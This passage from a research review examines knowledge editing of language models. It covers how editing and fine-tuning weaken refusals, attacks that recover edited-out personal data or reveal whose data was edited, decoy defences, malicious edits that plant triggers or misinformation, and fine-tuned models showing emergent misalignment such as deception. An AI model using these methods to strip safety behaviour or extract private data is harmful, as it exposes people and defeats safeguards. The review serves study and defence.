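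Models may also have backup refusal features. Joad and colleagues cite work by Prakash and colleagues on features that stay inactive until earlier ones are suppressed. If such features are common, a model could lose part of its usual refusal signal and still refuse.

### Four explanations and how to tell them apart

An edited model could lose refusals because harmful requests have keys that overlap with the edited ones, because weight changes accumulate, because the edits disturb a refusal direction, or because the whole model breaks down. These explanations predict different patterns, but they can be true together. For example, one edit could affect a harmful request through overlapping keys, and such effects could add up over many edits.

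| Explanation | Which refusals fail | Effect of a random weight change of the same size | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlapping keys | those for prompts that overlap with an edited key | small | mostly intact |
| Accumulated drift | more as total weight change grows, whatever the topic | similar to the real edits | declines as drift grows |
| Disturbed refusal direction | those for many kinds of harmful request | small | mostly intact |
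| General breakdown | nearly all, along with ordinary answers | similar, if the change is large enough | collapses at the same time |

Overlap is the most plausible explanation for the effects of a single edit. It fits the damage to facts about the same subject in Takahashi and colleagues' models, and Hazra and colleagues' finding that harmful edits mostly affected their own topic. To test it directly, one could compute $p$ for each harmful request before an edit, then check whether the requests the model stops refusing are those with the highest values.

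There is good evidence that accumulated drift causes general breakdown. *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* found that repeated edits progressively disrupt the dominant directions of the original weights, and that this disruption closely tracks the loss of general ability. The stable methods that Ma and colleagues studied fit this pattern because they keep each update small.

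The amount of interference between edits matters more than the number of edits. Liu and colleagues showed this by computing keys from the last word of the prompt instead of the subject. A last word such as "is" appears in many prompts, so the edits overlap much more. With the subject's key and protection for earlier edits, LLaMA3-8B had an efficacy of 95.6% and an MMLU score of 59.8% after 2,000 edits. With the last word's key, efficacy was 54.7% after only 300 edits, and the model had collapsed by 2,000. The last word may also be a worse place to store a fact for other reasons, so overlap may not explain the whole difference. BetaEdit has a related weakness because several edits about the same subject also overlap.

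General breakdown of the model probably explains most of the changes in refusals beyond about 5,000 AlphaEdit edits. It would not explain the earlier rise in Llama's unsafe responses if the model's general ability was still intact then. A disturbed refusal direction would fit the earlier rise better, but no one has directly measured that direction in the edited model.

*RefusalGuard* (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on only ten harmful examples and tracked the part of its internal state associated with refusal. As harmful compliance rose, the refusal signal weakened and its direction drifted. The paper concludes that general forgetting alone does not adequately explain the loss of safety. Because the examples were harmful, the finding is only weak evidence about harmless factual edits, but the same measurements would work on an edited model. If the refusal signal weakened while the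 model's MMLU score stayed level, general breakdown could not be the main cause of the weakening.

A second test would be to repair the edited model's refusal direction and see whether refusals return. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) proposes doing this for fine-tuned models by transferring the original model's refusal direction into the new weights. If this restored an edited model's refusals, it would suggest that the model could still understand requests and had lost only part of its tendency to decline them. A model that had broken down would still produce garbled or indiscriminate responses after the repair.

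Strengthening a refusal direction makes even an undamaged model refuse more, so a rise in refusals after the repair would not by itself prove that editing had disturbed the direction. The model would also have to go back to answering harmless requests at its original rate, and the repair would need to have a larger effect than an equally large change in a random direction.

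## Does editing personal data out of a model protect it?

An edit that replaces Alice's phone number usually stops the model from giving the number when someone asks for it directly. It protects her much less against someone who has downloaded the model's weights. That person may still be able to recover the number from the edited model, and the weight change can reveal that the edit was about Alice. The edit could also, in principle, make the model output somebody else's data. Researchers have mostly tested these leaks separately, and the tests assume different kinds of access to the model.

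### Recovering the deleted answer

Patil, Hase and Bansal (2023), in *Can Sensitive Information Be Deleted From LLMs?*, argued that editing should protect private facts better than refusal training, because a model that merely declines to give a fact still contains it. They used ROME and MEMIT to make GPT-J answer "dummy" to questions it had previously answered correctly, then tried to recover the original answers.

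The attacker already knows the question and gets up to 20 guesses. Some attackers can check guesses one by one, as with passwords. Others can use all of them at once, for example by emailing every guessed address. And people would hardly accept that their number was gone if the model reliably produced a list of 20 numbers that included it.

One attack needed only the ability to send text to the model. It rephrased the question and collected the answers, since an edit holds for most rephrasings but not all. The other attack needed access to the weights. It used the logit lens, a technique that translates a transformer's internal state after each layer into a ranking of possible next tokens. The deleted answer often ranked high in the middle layers and disappeared only towards the end, so the edit had changed the output but left traces of the answer in earlier layers.

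After ROME edits to CounterFact facts, an attacker with 20 guesses recovered the original answer 38% of the time using the model's internal states and 29% of the time using only rephrased prompts. A single guess from the internal states was right 18% of the time. MEMIT edits leaked the original answer more often, up to 89% of the time on zsRE. Patil and colleagues suggest this may be because MEMIT spreads its change over several layers, or because its edits were weaker.

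They also tried a defence that makes both the middle layers' rankings and the final output as uninformative as possible. The table gives the percentage of CounterFact answers they recovered within 20 guesses. The internal-state column shows the better of two versions of that attack.

| Edit | From internal states | By rephrasing |
|---|---|---|
| ROME, standard | 37.7 | 29.0 |
| ROME, with defence | 2.4 | 27.9 |
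| MEMIT, standard | 72.6 | 49.3 |
| MEMIT, with defence | 39.0 | 50.8 |

With ROME, the defence removed nearly all traces from the internal states but did almost nothing against rephrased questions. Including rephrased questions in the edit helped only if the attacker used exactly the same rephrasings. A more aggressive edit reduced the leak but lowered accuracy on neighbouring facts by about 28 points.

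These rates may overstate how easily an attacker could recover a phone number. The answer to many CounterFact questions is a language, a country or a city, and 20 sensible guesses at someone's native language would often include the right one without any access to the model. Nobody can guess a phone number that way. All the answers in the experiment were also a single token long, whereas a phone number would require several correct tokens in a row.

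### What happened with real addresses and phone numbers

In *Private Memorization Editing*, Ruzzetti, Xompero and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-J and two smaller models on real personal data. All three models were trained on the Pile, a public text collection, so the researchers could check what was in the training data. They took 3,333 email addresses, 4,503 phone numbers and 4,550 URLs, which can contain login details, from the Pile. They gave each model the 50, 100 or 200 tokens that came before an item in the training text and counted how often it continued with the correct item.

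They then edited the leaked items out, replacing each with a harmless placeholder. Their own method, PME, uses the same batch formula as MEMIT but changes every layer in proportion to how much it contributed to the original output. All the edits used the 200-token prompts. The table shows how many correct items GPT-J still produced.

| Data | Prompt length | Unedited | PME | MEMIT | GRACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
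| Emails | 50 | 353 | 1 | 1 | 313 |
| Emails | 200 | 537 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| Phone numbers | 50 | 99 | 1 | 1 | 99 |
| Phone numbers | 200 | 161 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| URLs | 50 | 112 | 2 | 39 | 112 |
| URLs | 200 | 168 | 2 | 16 | 2 |

PME and MEMIT removed nearly all the email addresses and phone numbers, even for prompts shorter than those used for editing. GRACE worked almost perfectly when the attacker used the exact 200-token prompt, but when the attacker used only the last 50 tokens of the same passage, the model still output 313 of the 353 addresses and every phone number. A developer who tested only the prompts used for editing would have concluded that GRACE had deleted the data. GRACE's codebook probably failed to match the shorter prompts, as it did with rephrased zsRE questions.

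Attackers who knew only a person's name did much worse. Their prompts extracted at most 68 email addresses from any unedited model. In GPT-J, name-based prompts recovered 114 items before editing. After the researchers edited all the leaked items out together, such prompts recovered three items with MEMIT and none with PME.

This is the most encouraging evidence that an edit can protect personal data, but the attack was mild. It made one attempt per prompt, took the model's most probable output, and did not use the model's internal states. Ruzzetti and colleagues say that repeated queries need more study. Patil and colleagues' results suggest that 20 attempts with varied wording would recover more of the data.

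An edit also removes only what the developer has found. *PATCH* (2025) weakens internal connections shared by several kinds of personal data instead of editing items one by one. It relied on a tagging tool with an accuracy of about 86% to find names and other details in court records. Some secrets don't look like personal data, such as a remark that is sensitive only because of who made it.

### Splitting the same text into different tokens

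A more recent attack, from September 2026, recovers the old answer by changing how the question is split into tokens, while leaving its text unchanged. Before a model reads a text, a program called a tokenizer splits it into tokens, always in the same way. But the model's vocabulary allows many other splits. "Seattle", for instance, might normally be one token but could also be split into "Sea" and "ttle". Models still understand much of a text that has been split unusually.

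The ROME update suggests that an edit applies less strongly when the subject's name is split differently, because the name's new key overlaps less with the edited one. If the model still recognises the subject, it may then give the old answer.

In *The Tokens Remember*, Baser, Nawal and colleagues (2026) tested this on five instruction-trained models with 8 to 13 billion weights, using six editing and unlearning methods that included MEMIT and AlphaEdit. On average, 38.6% of the alternative splits brought back the old answer, with rates from about 20% to 59% depending on the model, method and dataset. AlphaEdit usually had a lower rate than MEMIT, but its rate was never close to zero.

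Unedited models don't always give the right answer to an unusual split either, so an edited model has to be compared with the original. When Baser and colleagues used MEMIT to edit facts about real authors in Llama 3, the share of alternative splits that produced the old answer fell from 70.1% to 43.8%. The edit worked on the normal form of the question but blocked well under half of the alternative splits that had produced the old answer.

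Searching for splits likely to avoid the edit recovered the original answer on the first guess 60.9% of the time and within five guesses 74.5% of the time. Random splits recovered it 30.7% and 36.9% of the time. The facts again came from benchmarks, not private records, but lucky guessing is a much less likely explanation for a 61% success rate with one guess than for 38% with 20 guesses.

The attacker needs the question and the edited model's weights and internal states, but not the original model or any knowledge of the editing method. A company that runs a model on its own servers and accepts only text controls how that text is split, which blocks this attack. A developer who releases the weights can't control the splitting.

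The method can also detect whether a fact has been edited, but it is only accurate enough to check facts already suspected of being edited. On Llama 3 with CounterFact, it caught 87% of edited facts and wrongly flagged 15% of unedited ones. If only one of 1,000 facts had been edited, checking them all would produce about 150 false alarms.

Closing the gap is possible, but it disturbs neighbouring facts. Baser and colleagues repeatedly used MEMIT to cover the splits that still recovered the old answer after the previous edit. After four rounds, the share of such splits had fallen from 32% to 4%, but the disturbance to neighbouring facts was 8.6 times as large. Plain fine-tuning reduced the share to 8%, with 5.2 times the disturbance. The team chose neighbouring facts with very similar internal representations, so the damage to a typical fact may be smaller.

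### How the weight change shows whose data was edited

The attacks described so far require the attacker to know which question to ask. The attack by Sun and colleagues infers the questions from the weight change, starting with their subjects.

For a single ROME edit, the rows of $\Delta W$ are multiples of $k_*^\top C^{-1}$, so multiplying by $C$ leaves multiples of the key $k_*$ itself. The earlier example with existing keys $(1,0)$ and $(1,1)$ shows this. The bottom row of the weight change was $(-2,2)$, which doesn't look much like the edited key, $(1,0)$. After the correction,

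$$\begin{pmatrix}-2&2\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}-2&0\end{pmatrix},$$

which is a multiple of the key.

A batch of edits is harder to untangle, because the MEMIT formula also has the new keys inside the inverse: $\Delta W = RK_1^\top(C+K_1K_1^\top)^{-1}$. A short piece of algebra gets them out. Multiplying out both sides confirms that

$$(I+K_1^\top C^{-1}K_1)\,K_1^\top = K_1^\top C^{-1}\,(C+K_1K_1^\top).$$

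Multiply on the left by the inverse of the first bracket and on the right by the inverse of the last one. This gives

$$K_1^\top(C+K_1K_1^\top)^{-1} = (I+K_1^\top C^{-1}K_1)^{-1}K_1^\top C^{-1}.$$

Putting this into the MEMIT formula and multiplying by $C$ leaves

$$\Delta W\,C = A\,K_1^\top, \qquad\text{where}\qquad A = R\,(I+K_1^\top C^{-1}K_1)^{-1}.$$

The rows of $K_1^\top$ are the edited subjects' keys, so every row of the corrected weight change $\Delta W\,C$ is a weighted sum of those keys. Unless some keys or residuals are redundant, its row space is the full span of the keys, with dimension equal to the number of edits.

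The attacker can't recover the individual keys from this, only the space they span together, but that is enough to test whether a given name was edited. The attacker uses the old model to compute the name's key, then measures how much of the key's length lies in the span. For an edited subject, it should be nearly all. In Llama-3-8B, a key has 14,336 components, and a random vector of that size would have only about 8% of its length in the span of 100 keys. Real keys are more alike than random vectors, but they turned out to be distinct enough for the test to work.

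The attacker doesn't need the exact wording of the edit for this test. Sun and colleagues found that the model produced very similar keys for the same person in quite different sentences. AlphaEdit's projection removes part of each key from the weight change, but what remained was enough to identify the subjects.

The researchers used the model's confidence to find which fact about the subject had changed. An edit makes the model almost certain of its new answer, so its uncertainty falls much more for the edited statement than for others. Once they knew the subject and the statement, they could get the original answer from the old model. The table gives results in percent after 100 MEMIT edits.

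| Facts | Model | Subjects identified | Original answer, first guess | Original answer, within 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact | GPT-J | 95 | 35 | 78 |
| CounterFact | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 99 | 32 | 74 |
| CounterFact | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 94 | 33 | 81 |
| zsRE | GPT-J | 99 | 28 | 62 |
| zsRE | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 99 | 7 | 42 |
| zsRE | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 98 | 25 | 65 |

The attack was much better at identifying subjects than at recovering answers. It did particularly poorly on zsRE, where the statements are questions with more complicated wording. Sometimes the edit had also made the model more certain about related statements. After an edit about where the band Anaal Nathrakh was created, the true statement ranked 17th, behind statements such as one about where its "headquarters" were.

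### How realistic is this attack?

Sun and colleagues assume that the attacker has both versions of the model, knows the editing method and its settings, and has lists of candidate subjects and statements that include the true ones. The attacker also needs the matrix $C$, but about 100 samples of ordinary text were enough to estimate it for MEMIT.

The list of candidate subjects can be very long with little loss of accuracy. When the list grew from 2,000 to 10 million names, the share of subjects identified in Llama-3 on CounterFact fell only from 99% to 96%. The attack also identified 98% of subjects when ten batches of 100 edits were made before the comparison.

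A bigger restriction is that the attacker needs the model from both before and after the edit. When a developer publishes a corrected version of an open model, anyone who kept the old one has both. A company that never releases its weights doesn't expose how the edit changed them. But an attacker who could see only the two models' output probabilities still identified 96% of the subjects in a batch of ten MEMIT edits to Llama-3, though only 68% in a batch of 100.

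That person already has Alice's number, because the old model contains it. Before the edit, they could have asked for it but had no reason to ask about Alice rather than millions of other people. The edit gives them a reason, and a batch of deletion requests becomes a list of people whose data somebody thought worth removing. Editing the new version can't delete the number from copies of the old one, but it can draw attention to the number.

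Sun and colleagues tested benchmark facts, not real personal records. A private person may share a name with many others, or appear so rarely in the training text that the model has no distinctive key for them, which could make the attack less accurate. They also tested only ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit. PME's weight change has the same algebraic structure as MEMIT's, but its keys come from the end of the passage before the private data and not from the person's name, so a list of names might not match them. (The traces that edits leave can also be useful, since they help defenders to detect and reverse malicious edits.)

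### Hiding the edit among decoys

As a defence, Sun and colleagues mix the keys of unrelated real subjects into the weight change. For a single edit, they replace the key $k_*$ in the update's row with

$$\tilde k = k_* + \alpha k_d,$$

where $k_d$ is the decoy's key, scaled to the same length, and $\alpha$ is the strength of the disguise. The new update is

$$\Delta W = \frac{r\,\tilde k^\top C^{-1}}{\tilde k^\top C^{-1}k_*}.$$

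The edited subject still receives exactly the residual $r$, but an attacker who corrects for $C$ now finds $\tilde k$ and not $k_*$.

In the simplest two-number example from earlier, $C$ is the identity, $k_* = (1,0)$ and $r = (0,-2)$. With the decoy $(0,1)$ and a strength of 5, the disguised key is $(1,5)$, which is much closer to the decoy than to the edited subject. The bottom row of the weight change becomes $(-2,-10)$. The output for $(1,0)$ shifts by $(0,-2)$, as intended, but the output for the decoy shifts by $(0,-10)$. An ordinary edit wouldn't have changed the decoy's output. The better the decoy hides the real subject, the more the edit disturbs what the model has learned about the decoy.

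The next table shows how well this worked for 100 CounterFact edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The attacker ranks about 2,000 candidates by how likely each is to be an edited subject. A larger average rank means the true subjects are further down the list and better protected. Efficacy ranges from 0 to 1.

| Strength | MEMIT, average rank | MEMIT, efficacy | AlphaEdit, average rank | AlphaEdit, efficacy |
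|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 51 | 0.95 | 51 | 0.94 |
| 1 | 149 | 0.98 | 150 | 0.99 |
| 3 | 206 | 0.96 | 235 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 394 | 0.96 | 399 | 1.00 |
| 7 | 634 | 0.91 | 614 | 0.46 |

A perfect attack would rank the 100 true subjects first, giving them an average rank of 50.5, so the attack is almost perfect without the defence. A random order would give an average of about 1,000. With the defence at strength 5, the average is 394. The true subjects are much harder to identify and the edits work as well as before, but the attacker can still rank the subjects far better than chance. At strength 7, AlphaEdit's edits mostly stop working.

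The defence was weaker on zsRE. With MEMIT, the average rank reached only 162 at strength 3. Increasing the strength to 4 raised the rank to 176 but lowered efficacy to 0.59.

Tests also show that the defence makes the model less accurate about the decoys. Llama-3 edited with MEMIT correctly answered 51% of CounterFact questions about the decoy subjects without the defence, and 36% with the defence at strength 5. With AlphaEdit, accuracy fell from 52% to 22%. If the decoys are people, the developer is protecting Alice by making the model more likely to state falsehoods about someone else. A developer could choose long-dead or fictional people as decoys, but an attacker might recognise them and rule them out.

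Sun and colleagues prove that nobody can tell from the structure of the weight change alone whether a developer used decoys. But the defence hides only whose data the developer edited. It isn't designed to stop someone recovering the old answer from the edited model by rephrasing the question or splitting it differently.

### Exposing somebody else's data

A model that no longer gives Alice's number has to output something else. If an edit only makes the old answer less probable, the next most probable answer could be a real number that belongs to Bob. Editing the model to output a placeholder makes this less likely for the edited prompt. But edits also affect answers to other prompts, and those answers might then include private data that the model had memorised but not previously revealed.

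Carlini and colleagues found a precedent in ordinary training in 2022, when they showed that removing the most exposed records from the training data and retraining could expose other people's records. They called this the privacy onion effect, because removing one layer uncovers the next.

There seem to be few direct tests of whether editing does the same. Ruzzetti and colleagues ran one by editing all the leaked email addresses, phone numbers and URLs out of GPT-J together. Across the three prompt lengths, the unedited model had given 2,179 correct items. (The paper also gives a total of 2,655, which seems to count one group of emails twice.) Only 5 remained after editing with PME and 20 after MEMIT. The researchers then looked for items that only the edited model produced.

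| Prompt length | Correct items, unedited | New correct items, PME | New correct items, MEMIT | All new items, PME | All new items, MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 564 | 0 | 4 | 74 | 422 |
| 100 | 749 | 0 | 1 | 54 | 391 |
| 200 | 866 | 0 | 1 | 56 | 376 |

By this count, editing protected hundreds of items and exposed at most a handful. PME exposed none.

However, the count may be too low, because the test treated an item as correct only if it was the one that followed that prompt in the training text. If the edited model answered a prompt about Alice with Bob's real address, the test would record a wrong answer even though Bob's address had leaked. MEMIT produced around 400 new addresses, numbers and URLs at each prompt length. The results don't show how many belong to real people, and many could be invented.

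The test also covered only one round of editing on an old model. Deletion requests arrive over months or years, so a developer would have to edit the same model repeatedly, and Ruzzetti and colleagues say the effects of this need more study. Because the Pile is public, researchers could search it for every new item that the edited GPT-J produces to see how many are real people's data.

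## How do the risks of editing differ from those of fine-tuning?

A small fine-tune can use as little data as a knowledge edit, change as few weights and look just as normal on standard tests, so the two differ mostly in degree. But a locate-then-edit method ties its change to a subject, while fine-tuning ties it to whatever the training examples have in common. Fine-tuning is therefore the greater danger to refusals in general. It can also change models whose weights are secret, if the provider offers fine-tuning as a service.

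### The case that editing is a separate danger

Youssef and colleagues argue that knowledge editing poses serious risks of its own. It takes little compute and is freely available, precise and hard to notice. Researchers have already used it to insert bias, misinformation and hidden triggers, and Hazra and colleagues used it to make models give unethical answers. Anyone can then publish the altered model, and few institutions check for such changes.

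Toolkits such as EasyEdit come with example code, so an attacker needs little programming skill. Editing is also fast. After its initial training, MEND took less than 7 seconds to change ten facts in LLaMA-7B. MEMIT, which needs no such training, took almost 170 seconds.

The next table gives part of the comparison with fine-tuning. LoRA keeps the original weights fixed and trains small add-on matrices, called adapters. BitFit trains only the constants that layers add to their outputs.

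| Method | Examples needed to change one fact | Share of weights |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | thousands | 100% changed |
| LoRA | hundreds | about 1% added |
| BitFit | hundreds | about 0.01% changed |
| MEND | 1 | up to 4% changed |
| MEMIT | 1 | up to 3.4% changed |
| ROME | 1 | up to 1% changed |
| IKE | 33 | none |

BitFit, a fine-tuning method, can change about a hundredth as many weights as the editing method ROME, so the share of weights changed does not distinguish editing from fine-tuning. The number of examples seems to be a more decisive difference, but other work contradicts this.

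Youssef and colleagues also answer some objections, including the claim that editing ruins models and is therefore useless to an attacker. They reply that improved versions of ROME avoid the sudden collapses that some single edits caused. An attacker who wants to plant one falsehood also needs only one edit, so the damage from many successive edits hardly matters in that case.

Another objection is that editing adds no new risk, since unedited models are already biased and state falsehoods. One reply is that an edit can be more targeted, so tools that look for systematic patterns of bias or misinformation may miss it. This is a good reason to think that an edited model can be worse than an unedited one, but it doesn't show that editing is worse than fine-tuning, which can also plant a single claim.

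### Fine-tuning can also work from one example

In *Model Editing by Standard Fine-Tuning*, Gangadhar and Stratos (2024) matched or beat specialised editors on zsRE and CounterFact using ordinary fine-tuning with two small changes. They trained the model only on the answer, not the wording of the prompt, and added rephrased prompts and unedited facts to the training data.

Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing*, found that one reason fine-tuning did poorly in earlier comparisons was that they usually trained the model on one fact until it had memorised it, then moved on to the next, so later facts overwrote earlier ones. Normal fine-tuning goes through the whole set several times. With 1,000 zsRE facts, making only this change raised one fine-tuning method's success rate from 75.3% to 99.7% on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 41.1% to 100% on Mistral-7B.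 Training on several facts at a time then reduced the damage to general ability.

Their final method trains a single matrix or layer, using one question and answer per fact. In Llama-3-8B it trains the second feed-forward matrix of layer 22, the same kind of matrix that ROME rewrites. The method made 100,000 edits without reducing general ability and worked on models with up to 72 billion weights. It is both fine-tuning and knowledge editing, so the amount of data and the number of weights trained can't distinguish the two.

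### Fine-tuning weakens refusals more broadly

The classic evidence on refusals comes from *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023). The researchers fine-tuned the chat version of Llama 2 7B and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, sent the models 330 harmful instructions from 11 categories, and had GPT-4 rate each response from 1 to 5. The table gives the percentage of responses with the worst rating. Alpaca and Dolly are ordinary collections of instructions with helpful answers.

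| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo, before | GPT-3.5 Turbo, after | Llama 2, before | Llama 2, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples | 1.8 | 88.8 | 0.3 | 50.0 |
| 100 harmful examples | 1.8 | 91.8 | 0.3 | 80.0 |
| Alpaca | 5.5 | 31.8 | 0.3 | 16.1 |
| Dolly | 4.5 | 23.9 | 0.6 | 12.1 |

Training GPT-3.5 Turbo on the ten harmful examples cost less than $0.20, so low cost is not unique to editing either. The results from benign data are more relevant to ordinary developers. One pass through the Alpaca dataset unintentionally made both models comply with far more harmful instructions. Higher learning rates and smaller batches generally made this worse.

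Edits have weakened safety less than fine-tuning has. A thousand harmless edits had no clear effect in Wang and colleagues' tests, and one harmful edit to the same Llama 2 model raised the rate of unethical responses by 2 points outside the edit's own topic. Fine-tuning on ten harmful examples raised the rate by 50 points across all 11 categories combined. The judges and requests differed, and ten examples are more than one edit, but the gap is too large for the choice of judge to explain.

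### Misalignment far from the training topic

Fine-tuning can also change a model's answers to questions unrelated to the training data. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write code with security flaws. The model then behaved badly on subjects unrelated to coding, an effect they call emergent misalignment and first reported in 2025. About 20% of its answers to a selected set of unrelated questions were misaligned, compared with none before training, according to Nature Asia's Japanese summary of the paper, *人工知能:整合性のとれていない大規模言語モデルはタスク間で悪影響を広げる可能性がある*.

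In November 2026, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, compared eight open models, each fine-tuned on 13 datasets. They measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and discrimination, on prompts outside the training topic. If fine-tuning raises the rate of a behaviour from $r$ to $r'$, they score the shift as

$$\frac{r'-r}{1-r}.$$

A rise from 20% to 60% counts as 0.5 because it is half of the largest possible rise. The table gives averages for six of the models, with changes in refusal rate and general ability in percentage points.

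| Model | Misalignment shift | Change in refusals | Change in ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | −6.3 | −6.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | −4.1 | −1.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | −2.8 | +1.0 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | +2.5 | +1.3 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | +0.9 | +0.3 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | 0.0 | +0.2 |

Refusal rates changed little, and Gemma-3-12B refused slightly more often while behaving worse. Emergent misalignment and lost refusals are therefore separate problems, and testing for one can miss the other. For 12 of the datasets, Domingues and colleagues also trained control models on the same prompts with good answers, and these models showed almost no shift. This is strong evidence that the bad answers caused the misalignment.

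Ministral's loss of ability may account for part of its high score. Qwen3.8-27B may have resisted because its unusual architecture left the adapters less to modify. The two newest models had the smallest shifts, but model size made no clear difference.

Other follow-ups are more sceptical. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found consistent emergent misalignment in only 2 of 12 open models, mainly among the largest, and avoided most of it by stopping training earlier. *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) reproduced the effect but found it depended heavily on superficial features of the training data. The disagreement about how large the effect is may come from different tests and training settings. The effect is real, but its strength in a given model is hard to predict.

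The closest result for editing comes from Chen and colleagues' experiment, in which racial bias rose after an edit about gender, though the model may only have become more likely to answer.

### Why ten examples spread further than one edit

The size of the weight change doesn't explain why the effects of fine-tuning spread further than those of editing. Domingues and colleagues cite work in which a single rank-one adapter was enough to cause emergent misalignment. Such an adapter has the same form as a ROME edit, a column multiplied by a row. But the two methods choose the row differently, so they affect different inputs.

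Suppose the key of every request has a 1 in its first coordinate, for whatever all requests have in common, and a 1 in another coordinate of its own. Training has to shift the layer's output by the same vector $r$ for $n$ different requests. In this simple linear case, gradient descent finds the smallest weight change that does so, which is $r$ multiplied by the row

$$a^\top = \frac{1}{n+1}\,(n,\,1,\,\dots,\,1).$$

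Each training request receives $n/(n+1) + 1/(n+1) = 1$ times the shift, as required. A new request matches only the first coordinate, so it receives $n/(n+1)$ of the shift, which is half after one example and 91% after ten.

ROME reduces this spread through the matrix $C$, which penalizes changes along common directions more heavily. If $C$ has the value 9 for the shared coordinate and 1 for each of the others, a new request receives $n/(n+9)$ of the shift after $n$ edits with the same residual. This is only 10% after one edit, but still 53% after ten.

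Real fine-tuning involves many layers and is more complex than this calculation, but the calculation suggests why training on varied examples of harmful compliance affects requests on every topic. The examples share little except compliance, so the model learns compliance most strongly. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* reports something similar in real models, which can learn bad behaviour that stays within the training topic, although the general version is more stable and more efficient.

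Editing a single fact differs from fine-tuning in design because it focuses on one subject. This difference shrinks as the number of edits grows, if they all push the model towards the same behaviour.

### Both look normal on tests of ability

Youssef and colleagues call editing stealthy because it leaves unrelated knowledge and general ability mostly intact. Mao and colleagues tested this on Llama3-8B-Instruct with both editing and fine-tuning. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over five edits that taught unsafe behaviour. The scores without an edit and with ROME match Huang and colleagues' figures for edits towards bad behaviour, so only the fine-tuning and IKE scores are new.

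| Test | No edit | ROME | Fine-tuning | IKE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (yes/no questions) | 62.20 | 61.76 | 61.16 | 62.00 |
| Natural Questions (facts) | 33.00 | 33.52 | 33.20 | 33.56 |
| GSM8K (arithmetic) | 99.60 | 99.56 | 99.60 | 99.40 |
| NLI (whether one statement follows from another) | 85.20 | 84.56 | 85.12 | 85.20 |

Fine-tuning moved BoolQ slightly more than ROME did, but ROME moved the NLI score more. No score changed by much more than one point. On these tests, a small fine-tune is about as inconspicuous as an edit. The results for Llama 2 7B were similar, with somewhat larger fluctuations. (Its arithmetic score before editing was 92.3%, far above what that model normally gets on GSM8K, so this version of the test was probably easier than usual.)

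None of these tests measures refusal or detects damage to other facts, such as the many unrelated answers that ROME changed in Mao and colleagues' main comparison. An edit can be easy to notice if the tester asks about the right facts.

ROME was more reliable than fine-tuning at planting individual falsehoods. Llama3-8B recalled 100% of the false facts meant for multi-step questions after editing, compared with 57% after fine-tuning. But the fine-tuned model gave the attacker's intended final answer in 37% of cases, compared with 21% for the edited model. ROME did slightly better on final answers for three of the other four models, so neither method was consistently more useful to an attacker.

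*Leveraging Association Context Retrieval in Knowledge Editing to Build White-Box Attacks* (Maksimov, Aletov et al., 2026) found that edits can reduce refusals with less unintended change than removing a refusal direction, although the edits were less effective on a newer model.

Editing and fine-tuning differ more clearly in the traces they leave in the weights. A ROME edit changes one matrix in a regular way, so comparing the edited model with the original can reveal the edited subject. Full fine-tuning changes every matrix, so the same comparison easily shows that someone has altered the model, but it is harder to tell what they taught it. Someone who has only the altered model can't make this comparison.

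### Do edits survive later fine-tuning?

Many developers fine-tune models they download. If fine-tuning removed earlier edits, malicious edits would be less of a threat, but useful corrections would be lost too. Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2026) tested this in 254 configurations in *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, first released in November 2025. They edited models with MEMIT, AlphaEdit or MEND and then fine-tuned them on unrelated questions.

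On zsRE, the success rate of MEMIT and AlphaEdit edits fell by an average of 38% after full fine-tuning and by just under 30% after LoRA or DoRA, a variant of LoRA. These are relative declines, so most of the original success remained. The declines differed greatly between models. A few entries in the paper's tables look miscopied, so the figures are approximate.

| Model | Decline after full fine-tuning, % | Decline after LoRA or DoRA, % |
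|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 5 | 19–24 |
| GPT2-XL | 35 | 42–45 |
| Llama 2 7B | 74 | 20–26 |

Fine-tuning usually removed more of AlphaEdit's edits than of MEMIT's. Cheng and colleagues suggest that AlphaEdit stores its edits in directions that existing knowledge doesn't use, so later training can overwrite them without any penalty. They also found that editing changed the models' internal states slightly, mostly from the edited layers onwards, while fine-tuning changed them more, in every layer and in a different direction.

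The steep decline for Llama 2 may mean that full fine-tuning left the model without a clear preference between the old and new answers, not that it undid the edits. On CounterFact, which only compares the new answer with the old one, the success rate ended between 47% and 49% in five of the six tests, regardless of the editor or the number of edits. These rates are close to chance and well above the rate before editing, which was about 20%.

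A developer can't assume that fine-tuning a maliciously edited model will restore its original answers, because fine-tuning can remove an edit and leave a different wrong answer. For example, one edit changed a model's answer about where the engraver Laurent Cars worked from Paris to Philadelphia. After fine-tuning, the model answered London.

Cheng and colleagues also report that fine-tuning only some layers removes more edits than fine-tuning all of them. The evidence for this is doubtful, because the all-layer figures in their Llama 2 comparison are identical to those they give elsewhere for GPT2-XL. Of 100 edits made with AlphaEdit, 66% still worked after fine-tuning only the edited layers, and 72% after fine-tuning only the others. Llama 2's own all-layer figures were 61% and 66%, depending on the method. By those figures, fine-tuning only the unedited layers preserves slightly more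 edits than fine-tuning every layer.

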